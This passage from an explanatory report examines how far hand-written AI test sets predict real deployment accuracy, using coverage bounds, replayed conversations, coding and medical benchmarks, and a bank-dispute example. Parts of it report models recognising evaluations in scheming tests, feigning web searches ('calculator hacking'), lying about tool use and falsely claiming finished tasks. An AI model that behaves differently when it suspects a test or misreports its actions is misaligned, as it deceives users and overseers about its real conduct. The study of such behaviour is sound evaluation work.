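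Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance in essentially the same way, but they compare a model's training data with the data it is later used on, rather than a test set with real use. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could occur because Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, because similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, or because Maryland has kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data.

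Of the bank's 300 disputes, 180 are routine and 120 are unusual. Suppose real use also includes a type of dispute that nobody thought of.

| Type of dispute | Cases in the set | Right | Accuracy on the set | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 180 | 178 | 98.9% | 90% |
| Unusual | 120 | 113 | 94.2% | 9% |
| Missing from the set | 0 | – | Unknown | 1% |

If real disputes are as easy as the written ones of the same type, the first two rows contribute 0.90 × 98.9 + 0.09 × 94.2 = 97.5 points. The missing type contributes between zero and one point, depending on how many the assistant gets right. Accuracy in real use is therefore between 97.5% and 98.5%, a little better than the raw score. The raw score is lower because 40% of the disputes the staff wrote were unusual, and these pulled the average down.

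Now suppose the assistant gets only 96% of real routine disputes and 80% of real unusual ones right. The first two rows then contribute 0.90 × 96 + 0.09 × 80 = 93.6 points, and the range is 93.6% to 94.6%. The formula divides the gap, in percentage points, as follows.

| | Real cases as easy as written ones | Real cases harder |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the set | 97.00 | 97.00 |
| Mix | +1.46 | +1.46 |
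| Difficulty | 0 | −3.91 |
| Missing types | −0.98 to +0.02 | −0.95 to +0.05 |
| Accuracy in real use | 97.48 to 98.48 | 93.60 to 94.60 |

Difficulty matters most in this example, and the 300 results contain no information about it. The Wilson interval for the unusual disputes alone is 88.4% to 97.1%. The assumed real accuracy of 80% is far outside that range because the interval describes accuracy on unusual disputes that staff would write.

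The ranges in the last row are one point wide because the assistant's accuracy on the missing 1% could be anything from 0 to 100%. They leave out sampling error, so they aren't confidence intervals. If the written cases of each type were random draws from real ones, the reweighted score would have a standard error of about 0.73 points, mostly from the routine disputes. One more failure among those would lower the reweighted score by half a point, nearly seven times as much as one more among the unusual ones. If the bank only wanted to estimate overall accuracy, it should have written more routine disputes.

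The effect of mix takes the least work to measure, because someone only has to sort a random batch of past disputes by type, without deciding the right verdicts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish scores weighted by the mix of cases in a few standard settings, where the data exist. For MT-Bench, a small fixed set of prompts, it suggests adding prompts by category and weighting them by how often users send each kind. Measuring the effect of difficulty takes more work, because the assistant has to answer real disputes and an expert has to judge the answers. To find missing types, someone has to read the real disputes that don't fit the list.

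How much of the gap falls under each heading also depends on how finely the bank divides disputes into types. Suppose that half of real routine disputes involve foreign currency, and that the assistant gets 93.1% of those and 98.9% of the others right, which averages 96%. If the staff wrote no foreign-currency disputes, the shortfall counts as a difference in difficulty when "routine" is a single type, but as a missing type when foreign currency is separate, even though the total gap is the same. Cai and colleagues likewise warn against reading much into how their method divides the effect of a changed mix between hard examples becoming more common and new ones appearing.

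Free-text messages don't always have an obvious type either. For data without neat categories, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which of the two data sets an example came from. They treat examples that the model can't classify with confidence as common to both, and compare difficulty mainly on those examples.

The formula also shows that the missing types can move accuracy in real use anywhere within a range as wide as their share, 1 − C. If nobody knows that share, the range could run from 0 to 100%. Kaur makes this argument about clean results, imagining harmful behaviour confined to inputs that are nearly absent from the test but make up nearly all of real use. A perfect score then puts no limit on the failure rate after launch. Nobody thinks the bank's situation is this extreme, but that judgement comes from knowledge of its customers, not from the 300 results.

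### Replaying real conversations

A tester with access to real inputs can use them instead of inventing any. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a large trial of this approach at OpenAI. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 categories of failure, such as hateful content or lies about using a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each failure as a forecast of its rate after release. After the release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rates.

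The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The team fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and it did so after a post-release update to the method. It made the other forecasts in retrospect.

Williams and colleagues compared the replayed conversations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of deliberately difficult prompts that the company already used in its safety tests. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

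The difficult prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The comparison therefore shows the effect of choosing hard cases instead of typical ones, and it doesn't test hand-written cases. Williams and colleagues expected the difficult prompts to predict real rates about as well as hand-written ones would, but they didn't check this.

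The gap between 92% and 54% is less decisive than it looks. Both methods were tested on the same 13 cases, and the replayed conversations did better on all five where the results differed. By McNemar's test, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate barely changed, the totals were 20 and 16. The methods then differed on eight cases, split 6 to 2, and equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

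Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on any of the extremist-content prompts, so the test showed no change from one release to the next, while the failure rate in real use rose, fell and rose again by factors between 2.5 and 18.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. A developer could assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations gave a better forecast than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no overall gain (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they did better in 8, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

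OpenAI's summary of its forecasting work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. One forecast was much further off. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

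To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. These inputs came from the right population, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the way the test ran the model. Most of the biggest errors had this cause. If the test had matched the live system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the three-part formula, errors caused by the way the test runs the model belong to the difficulty term, because the inputs are the same but the model does better or worse on them. A bank that replays old disputes could make the same kind of error if its test assistant reads tidy copies of account records instead of the live system.

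Real use also changes over time. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during those periods. A change in the bank's fees or a new kind of fraud would make its shares of 90%, 9% and 1% out of date.

Even this study leaves out business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

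The bank could run a small version before launch by giving the assistant 300 disputes drawn at random from last year's correspondence. This would replace the judgement sample with a random one, but people may not write to an assistant the way they write to staff.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

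These are good results for conversations two or three years out of date. But a 63.9% success rate is too low to settle a choice between two models on any one kind of failure. WildChat's conversations also come from users of OpenAI's own earlier models, an advantage that may not carry over to other companies' models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, so forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are hardly precise enough for planning.

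The forecasts were worst for six categories involving agent-like work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That can't be a simple ratio of average errors, because they also give an average factor of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories that include these six. Larger errors are still plausible for agent-like work, because WildChat contains so few conversations of that kind that it is close to a missing type in the formula. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

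### Cases that look like tests

A model may also treat a written case differently because it looks like a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The main clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

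A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. In 26.8% of transcripts from a group of tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation. The figure was 1.2% for tests of reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how a task is scored. It was 0.018% in real use and zero in the tests of ability, even though nearly all the ability tests were just as recognisable.

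This suggests that the bank should worry more about its test for serious misconduct than about its refund verdicts. A model may behave better than usual if it detects that its honesty is being tested, but it still has to work out the right refund verdict even if it detects a test. The evidence comes from one model and one selection of tests, so the rates for another hand-written set could be much lower. The bank could check its own set by mixing its 300 messages with real ones and asking a model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds, the bank's messages differ from real ones in some visible way, which may or may not affect the verdicts.

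### Comparing the wording of tests and real queries

Kaur compared the text of test cases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the safety suites whose sizes Kaur examined, with a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The queries came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other uses a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

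| Comparison | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are thus more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The two methods agree, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of either. But some of the gap is inevitable, because nearly every prompt in these suites asks for something harmful, while people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax. Two batches of ordinary queries might not resemble each other much either.

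Two further measures, which compare whole collections of prompts, place AdvBench and HarmBench about as far from each other as from ordinary queries. So the two suites don't seem to be samples from one population, even though they were built for the same purpose, and agreement between their results wouldn't show that either result holds in real use.

Similarity of wording is also weak evidence about accuracy. A staff-written dispute could use none of a real customer's words and be just as hard, or match the customer's style but leave out the one detail that makes the verdict difficult. The comparison can show that a test and real use differ, but it can't measure any of the three terms in the formula.

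Ordinary queries are only part of what a deployed model receives, and the worst harm is likely to come from people trying to misuse it. Safety tests such as AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as their designers intended. Kaur makes no claim about how close they are to real attacks, because no large public collection of such attacks seems to exist, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

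## How missing rare cases limit a result

Even a random batch of 300 disputes from last year's correspondence would leave out some kinds of dispute, most likely the rare ones. These fall under the missing-types term of the three-part formula, and how to fix the gap depends on why they are missing.

### Skipped, unimagined or left out

A random sample can miss a rare case by chance. Suppose 0.5% of disputes concern joint accounts whose holders disagree about who made a payment. The probability that 300 random disputes include none of these is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. Doubling the sample to 600 lowers it to 5%. But real use probably contains many rare types. With twenty types this rare, 300 random disputes would miss four or five on average and would include all twenty less than 1% of the time.

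No such formula exists for a dispute that nobody thought of. If the staff don't realize that someone might dispute a payment made after the account holder's death, they will leave it out of their first 300 cases and probably out of the next 3,000. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners whose products included banking chatbots. The practitioners described constant failures that nobody had anticipated during design and that appeared only when colleagues, testers or early users tried the system. One team had settled its model's standing instructions after three developers spent an hour or two typing in about 100 queries and liked the results.

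Researchers also leave rare cases out on purpose. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) compared six language models in English and Polish on written patient cases. Three physicians reviewed 54 cases, flagged those they considered "overly simplistic or excessively rare/complex", and agreed on a final 30. This was reasonable for comparing languages, because each model was given the same 30 cases in both. But the study also reports how often each model correctly judged whether a patient needed to go to hospital, which was 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in English. The physicians removed easy cases as well as rare ones, so their selection could have raised or lowered that figure. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues acknowledge that it may have introduced selection bias, and that the study had limited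 ability to evaluate rare triage errors with serious consequences.

A deliberate omission is the easiest of these to address, because the test's builders know what they removed and can report it. The bank's staff might sensibly drop any dispute on which two experts disagree, to keep doubtful verdicts out of the answer key. If they report dropping 25 disputes for this reason, readers at least know that the 97% excludes disputes that experts find hard.

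### How far missing types can move the score

Let c be the case coverage and a the accuracy on the covered part of real use. That part contributes ca to the overall accuracy. The uncovered part contributes nothing if the assistant gets all of it wrong, and 1 − c if it gets all of it right. The overall accuracy therefore lies between

ca and ca + 1 − c.

If the bank's test set covers 90% of real use and the assistant is right on 97% of that, its overall accuracy is between 87.3% and 97.3%. The missing disputes could lower its accuracy from 97% by as much as 9.7 percentage points but raise it by at most 0.3, because the assistant can score at most 3 points higher on them than on the others.

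The same reasoning applies when a test finds no serious errors. The zero-failure formula gave an upper bound of 0.99% for 300 cases without a serious error, but that bound applies only to the kinds of dispute the test set covers. In the worst case, every uncovered dispute ends in a serious error, which adds 1 − c to the bound.

| Case coverage | Overall accuracy if 97% of covered cases are right | Bound on serious errors after 300 clean cases |
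|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 0.99% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% to 97.0% | 1.09% |
| 99% | 96.0% to 97.0% | 1.98% |
| 90% | 87.3% to 97.3% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 48.5% to 98.5% | 50.5% |

At 99% coverage, the accuracy has hardly changed, but the bound on serious errors has doubled. Adding more cases of the covered types can't bring that bound below 1 − c. To show by testing alone that serious errors occur in fewer than one dispute in 1,000, the bank would have to know that its test set covers more than 99.9% of real use.

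The table leaves out sampling error. The Wilson interval for the covered part is 94.4% to 98.4%, which widens the range at 90% coverage to 85.0%–98.6%. This range is still valid only if the written disputes of each type are as hard as real ones.

The assistant could fail on every dispute of a missing type. Some disputes are rare because a special rule applies to them, and that rule may reverse the usual verdict. An assistant that doesn't know the rule would then be wrong nearly every time. But other results are possible. There are only two verdicts, so tossing a coin would get half of the missing disputes right, which would put overall accuracy at 92.3%. An assistant that has learned the bank's general rules might do nearly as well on the missing disputes as on the rest. Any range narrower than the worst-case one therefore relies on a judgement about how the assistant handles unfamiliar disputes.

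The bound is simple to calculate from c, but c is seldom known. Coverage depends on what customers send as well as on what the staff wrote, so nobody can calculate it from the 300 cases alone, and before launch there is no real use to compare them with. The staff may have covered all 40 types on their list, but the list leaves out any type they didn't think of. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, point out that sets of patient cases written by experts lack population weights, the numbers of real patients each case represents. Without such weights, a set that contains 90% of the types could cover 99% of real use or 30% of it.

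### Estimating the unseen share

If the bank can draw a random sample of past disputes, it can estimate the chance that the next dispute will be of a type not in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the sample size. If the bank draws 300 records and 24 types appear exactly once, the estimate is 24/300, or 8%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) recounts that Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma code and that I. J. Good published it in 1953.

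One way to understand the estimate is to set aside each of the 300 records in turn, as if it were the next one, and check whether its type appears among the other 299. It doesn't for the 24 records whose type occurs only once, so the next record is of a new type in 24 cases out of 300.

The mathematics agrees. A type that makes up a share p of real use appears exactly once in n random records with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

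Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that a type is absent from n − 1 records is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so this sum is the average share of real use made up of types that don't appear in n − 1 records. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one record smaller, and with 300 records that difference hardly matters.

Chang and colleagues compare several confidence intervals for the unseen share. The simplest one that suits this example is

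N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n,

where N₁ is the number of types seen once and N₂ the number seen twice. If ten types appear twice, the interval runs from 3.7% to 12.3%. A case set containing every type found in the 300 records would therefore cover about 92% of real use, and possibly as little as 88%. At 92% coverage and 97% accuracy on the covered part, the worst-case range for overall accuracy is 89.2% to 97.2%.

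All of this requires a random sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the same estimate to training data, also assumes independent draws from one distribution. Hand-written cases violate this assumption so badly that the estimate becomes meaningless. If the staff write ten variants of each of 30 templates, no type occurs exactly once, and the formula puts the unseen share at zero. If the same staff write 300 disputes of 300 different types, every type occurs once, and the formula puts the unseen share at 100%. The estimate changes only because the staff planned the cases differently, even though their knowledge of what customers send is the same.

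For a hand-written set, the bank can instead draw 300 random records and count how many belong to a type the staff covered. If 270 do, estimated coverage is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 86.1% to 92.9%.

Both estimates, like the three-part formula, depend on how narrow the types are. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Good-Turing ratio to track how often further sampling turns up something new. Its grouping method counts some paraphrases as separate types, which inflates the number of types seen once, so it treats the results as upper bounds. The bank would likewise get a higher unseen share if it counted late parcels from each shop as a separate type. If it used only the types "routine" and "unusual", it would find nothing missing. Coverage is therefore useful only if the types are narrow enough that the assistant's accuracy on one case is a reasonable guide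 to its accuracy on another of the same type.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who measured noise in repeated runs) tries to calculate gaps in testing without real-use data. It borrows from stereology, the study of what slices reveal about a solid object. The theory treats a model's abilities as a convex shape (one without dents) in a space of many dimensions, and each benchmark score as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. It assumes that a small change in ability produces a small change in the score, and that the relation is close to linear. Among 148 strong models, scores on twelve benchmarks were so correlated that they amounted to fewer than five independent measurements.

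The theory's headline figure is too large to be informative. For those twelve benchmarks, Wang calculates that two models with matching scores could differ by at most 27.6 units, 385 times the gap between the top two models. But the theory places all the models inside a ball with a radius of 7.3 units, so no two can be more than 14.6 apart. The figure therefore doesn't show that the real differences are large. A simpler experiment is more convincing. In 500 trials, Wang randomly split the twelve benchmarks into two halves, and in 92% of the trials a different model came first on each half.

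That is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead on a leaderboard, but it doesn't help the bank estimate its coverage. The theory is about choosing whole benchmarks, and a fault that affects one dispute in 200 would barely change any of the scores it analyses. It also assumes that scores are smooth and nearly linear, which poorly describes an assistant that is reliable until a case involves one unfamiliar rule. Wang states that "no deployment claim follows" from the results.

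### Wrong code that passed its tests

Programming benchmarks show what can happen when someone adds inputs that the original tests missed. Each HumanEval problem comes with a few tests, and a model's code counts as correct if it passes all of them. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the same problems but raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution.

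In one problem, the code must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data structure that doesn't keep its contents in order. The code passed every original test because the few elements in them happened to come out in the right order. It failed a new test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

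Across 26 models, pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9% on the new tests, depending on how many attempts each model had at a problem. Two openly available models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests overtook it on the new ones. Those models are now outdated, but later tests have had the same weakness. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which asks coding agents to fix faults in real software. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it fell to fifth place.

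A confidence interval around the old scores would not have shown this, because the checking improved while the problems stayed the same.

Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions fail on edge cases. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, ran all 164 solutions on the HumanEval+ tests, and 21 failed. They traced 16 of the failures to edge cases, such as zero, negative numbers, very large inputs or unusual combinations. They set the other five aside because the problem descriptions were ambiguous.

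Tanaka and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for the 16 faulty solutions in two styles, one using specific examples and the other checking general rules on many generated inputs. Each style exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and the two together exposed 13. One of the three they missed appears only when one input is 0 and another is 1. Asking a model for unusual cases is therefore an easy way to find some that the staff missed, but the model misses some too.

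These results don't measure how often the code would fail in real use, because a program generated most of the new inputs and users might never enter them. They do show that passing every test can mean little if all the tests are ordinary. The bank could try something similar by taking disputes the assistant got right and changing one detail in each, such as moving the claim to the last permitted day or reducing the disputed amount to zero.

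### Emergencies hidden by a good average

A medical simulation shows more directly how rare cases affect a score. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated 1,000 consultations with headache patients, divided equally among 33 diagnoses so that a rare emergency had about as many cases as migraine. They also varied how many standard clinical features the simulated doctor found out, from all 40 down to eight. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, then read the transcripts and gave advice.

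With complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 included the true diagnosis in its list of about five possibilities 97.5% of the time. For migraine and tension headaches, it did so every time, even with only eight features. But when the patient had a condition that threatened life or sight, it recommended routine follow-up or self-care in 7.0% of cases with complete transcripts and 42.9% of cases with eight features.

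The worst advice concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In cases where doctors would typically perform a lumbar puncture to check for it, both models advised against one every time the transcript contained 40% or fewer of the features. They did so even when they had listed the haemorrhage as a possible diagnosis.

The 97.5% doesn't reflect this, partly because it measures whether the model names the condition, not whether it gives safe advice. Even a test of advice could produce a high score if its cases followed real frequencies. Suppose 1% of headache consultations are emergencies, and the model gives unsafe advice in 42.9% of those and good advice in all other consultations. Its advice would then be right 99.6% of the time. A random sample of 300 consultations would include about three emergencies, and 28% of such samples would contain no unsafe advice.

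The figures for emergencies come from few cases. The 7.0% matches 3 patients out of 43, and the 42.9% matches 18 out of 42. Auger and Scott give an interval of 0.0% to 16.3% for the first figure, although a rate of zero is impossible once a failure has occurred. The Wilson interval for the same figure is 2.4% to 18.6%.

The test with eight features was also harsh, because the models couldn't ask the patient anything and the urgency question offered four levels of care but no option to request more information. A doctor with time for only eight questions would probably start with those that rule out an emergency. The 42.9% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a clinic. The 7.0% is harder to dismiss, because in those cases the transcript contained everything needed for the diagnosis.

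### Writing rare cases on purpose

Auger and Scott could find these errors because they chose to include many emergencies, and the freedom to choose cases is the best argument for building a test set by hand. To collect ten examples of a dispute that occurs once in 1,000 records, the bank would have to read about 10,000 random records, but its staff could write ten examples in a few days. Staff can also write disputes that no log contains yet, such as fraud that exploits a payment service the bank will launch next month. Seidel and colleagues make the same point about medical cases, where a random sample of patients would include many similar common complaints and might omit a rare but critical condition.

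Ten cases don't support a strong claim. If the assistant handles all ten correctly, its failure rate on disputes of that kind could still be as high as 26% under the zero-failure formula. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 cases with no failures, and lowering it to 1% would take 299, nearly as many as in the bank's whole test set. If the staff devoted the whole set to 30 rare types, with ten cases of each, the bound for each type would still be 26% with no failures. These figures also assume that the ten cases are independent and typical of their kind.

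Ten cases are much better at revealing a gross fault than an occasional one. If the assistant got half of all disputes of a given kind wrong, ten independent cases would include at least one failure 99.9% of the time. If it got one in ten wrong, the ten cases would miss the fault 35% of the time. A few examples of each kind of dangerous dispute are therefore enough to identify an assistant that has never learned the relevant rule, but they can't show that an assistant that knows the rule applies it dependably.

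### Building sets from records and from failures

Seidel and colleagues tried to combine the variety of a hand-built set with a known link to real use. They randomly drew 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments that Germany's medical on-call service recorded in one year. A clustering program sorted these into 593 groups of similar complaints. The team kept the 498 groups with at least 30 assessments, plus 16 smaller groups that consisted entirely of emergencies. For each of these 514 groups, an optimisation program constructed one typical patient, and a language model turned the patient's details into a short written case, or vignette.

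Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group, so a tester can convert failures into an estimated share of patients. The largest group contains 487 assessments. A triage tool that misjudged only that group's vignette would fail on 0.2% of the 514 vignettes but an estimated 1% of the covered patients. The 16 small emergency groups average 16 assessments each, so a failure on one of their vignettes would add about 0.03 percentage points to the weighted failure rate. The tester would have to report that failure separately, because the weights reflect how common a complaint is, not how dangerous it is.

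The method also gives two estimates of c, the share of cases covered. The 514 groups contain 96.8% of the sampled assessments. When the team compared the vignettes with the full year's records by similarity of meaning, only 90.1% of the records matched at least one vignette, which left about 313,000 assessments unmatched. If a tool is right on 97% of covered patients, its worst-case accuracy is 93.9% with the first estimate and 87.4% with the second. Even with millions of real records, the estimate of c depends heavily on what counts as a match.

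A test set can also miss rare cases within the groups it covers. Of the emergencies in the selected groups, 29% belong to groups in which most patients had a less urgent problem, and the typical patient for such a group will usually have that less urgent problem. These emergencies resemble ordinary complaints, so they may be the ones a triage tool is most likely to miss. No vignette describes a baby between five and eight weeks old, although the year's records include 5,660 of them. The vignettes also omit 20 of the 121 symptoms that the service records, and each of those 20 occurred in less than 0.5% of the sample.

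Seidel and colleagues acknowledge that reducing each group to one patient may underrepresent rare or unusual complaints. Doctors have not yet reviewed the whole set, and a preliminary review found some vignettes with contradictory timelines. A bank that used this method on its old disputes would get a good weighted list of common types, but its staff would still need to write cases for the rare ones.

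Lee and Kahng let the test set grow as failures appear, so that it can include cases nobody thought of. In their system, a language model reads the assistant's current instructions and proposes inputs that might be hard to handle. When the user marks a response as wrong and gives a reason, the system generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason holds more generally. All the labelled cases stay in the set, and the system tests each new version of the instructions on them.

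Sixteen university students used this system and a simpler one without generated cases to write instructions for moderating comments on a student forum or a restaurant review site. They spent up to ten minutes with each system.

| Average result | Simpler system | Growing test set |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases per participant | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Share of 24 categories covered | 49% | 58% |
| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 26.7% | 51.9% |

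The instructions also improved. On 20 real comments that weren't in the test sets, the moderation decisions agreed better with the participants' own judgements, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.69 instead of 0.56.

Participants had nearly 80% more cases but covered only about two more categories, and Lee and Kahng attribute part of the gain in categories to the larger number of cases. The 58% is a share of the categories on a list, not of real use, so it can't serve as c. The generated inputs are based on a model's predictions of what might go wrong, so the test sets will still lack any kind of comment that the model doesn't predict and the participant doesn't think of.

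The bank could use such a system to expand the staff's list quickly before launch. After launch, the staff could add each new kind of dispute that customers bring. They would have to keep these additions separate from any sample used to estimate accuracy, because a set that grows by collecting failures gets harder over time even if the assistant and its customers stay the same.

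## Whether hand-written cases are easier than real ones

In one of the bank's examples, the difficulty of real disputes lowered the assistant's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, but that figure was based on assumed accuracies. Several studies have now measured such gaps. Here, a written case is easier if the assistant does better on it than on real disputes of the same type, which means that a_k is larger than r_k in the three-part formula.

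### One dispute, written two ways

Suppose the bank refunds a payment for goods that never arrived if the delivery date has passed and the customer has already asked the shop for a refund. A staff member could write a case to test this rule, and a customer could raise the same problem, as follows.

| | Written case | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Message | I paid $84.99 to Northgate Shoes on 3 March. The boots were due on 10 March and never came. On 14 March I asked the shop for a refund and it refused. Do I qualify for one from you? | hi my boots STILL havent come, shop just keeps sending me the same email. my sister ordered the same day and got hers. also whats this 12.99?? can you sort it pls |
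| Account record | A payment of $84.99 to Northgate Shoes | Payments of $84.99 and $42.50 to NGS Retail, a refund of $42.50 from NGS Retail, and a payment of $12.99 to a streaming service |
| Required verdict | Refund | Refund for the boots, if the delivery date has passed and the customer has asked the shop for the money |

The hand-written message contains every fact the rule requires. The customer's message leaves out the delivery date and doesn't say whether the emails to the shop asked for a refund or only asked where the boots were. It is also harder to match to the account, because the shop appears there under another name and the customer doesn't give an amount.

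The customer raises two problems at once, and a different rule probably applies to the $12.99. Some details, such as the sister's order, are irrelevant, whereas everything in the hand-written message is relevant to the verdict. An assistant can do well on the hand-written case by matching each sentence to a condition in the rule.

The written case also has a known answer, because its author started from the rule. The realistic case has no definite answer until someone asks the customer two questions. A test that accepts only "refund" or "no refund" would mark a question as wrong, even though it is the best reply.

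Medical test sets often remove such complications on purpose. For *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) took 56 cases from a Chinese database of published case reports. Half of the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is common, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. The team excluded patients with other major illnesses that could confuse the diagnosis, and kept only confirmed cases with complete information. They acknowledge that this may produce higher scores than ordinary practice would. They didn't test the models on the excluded cases, so the size of any effect is unknown.

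Their study gives some idea of how much complete facts help. Each of four models first ranked possible diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing examination and laboratory results. For the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 9 of 28 cases, and its final diagnosis was right in 20. Doubao 1.5 improved from 10 cases to 22. For COPD, accuracy was between 82% and 93% at both stages. Missing facts may therefore reduce accuracy only a little in the bank's routine disputes but considerably in its unusual ones, where the first description fits several rules.

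### When people relay the facts

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured gap. This study is separate from the benchmark review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

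The researchers gave the full scenarios directly to three models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. They also recruited 1,298 people in the UK, who read the same scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Some consulted one of the three models, and the rest used any other source they liked, usually a search engine. Those who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the others at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

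The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% overstates the difference for a test like the bank's, because it compares the model's answers with people's answers. People sometimes ignored or forgot the model's correct suggestions. The study also measured how often the model itself mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation, which is a fairer comparison.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
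|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average dropped from 94.9% to 68.6%, so the model's own failure rate rose from about 5% to 31%. The rest of the loss happened between the model's suggestion and the participant's final answer. The bank would have a similar loss if customers misread a correct verdict, and a test that scores only the verdict can't detect it.

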